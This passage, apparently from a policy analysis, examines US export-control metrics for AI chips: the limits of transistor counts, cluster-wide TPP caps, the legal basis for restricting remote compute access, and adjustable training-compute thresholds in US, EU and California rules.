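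The weakness of transistor counts is that designers keep getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. The H100 has a TPP of about 200 per billion transistors and Rubin about 420. A 30-billion-transistor chip would therefore have a TPP of about 5,900 with Hopper's design and 12,500 with Rubin's.

A limit on whole clusters, like the 12 million TPP in the November rule, at least covers systems that link many weaker chips. If Nvidia sold four dies in one package instead of two, each chip's rating would double, but the cluster's total would stay the same. But someone has to find out who is using the cluster. Holland & Knight note that exporters must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, and that if the operator won't provide enough, the law presumes the exporter knew about the restricted use.

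The legal basis is uncertain as well. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because nothing is shipped to the customer. The bureau had also backed a bill that would give it power over such services, which suggests it once thought it needed new legislation to regulate them.

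Another option is a threshold that can be changed over time. The AI Diffusion framework controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an unreviewed summary in a database of AI laws, describes that threshold as adjustable. The EU's law also allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ figure as hardware becomes more efficient, and California's technology department has to review the definitions in the state's law every year. An adjustable threshold can be updated for any change in number formats, but developers planning a training run a year ahead can't be sure whether the run will be above or below it.
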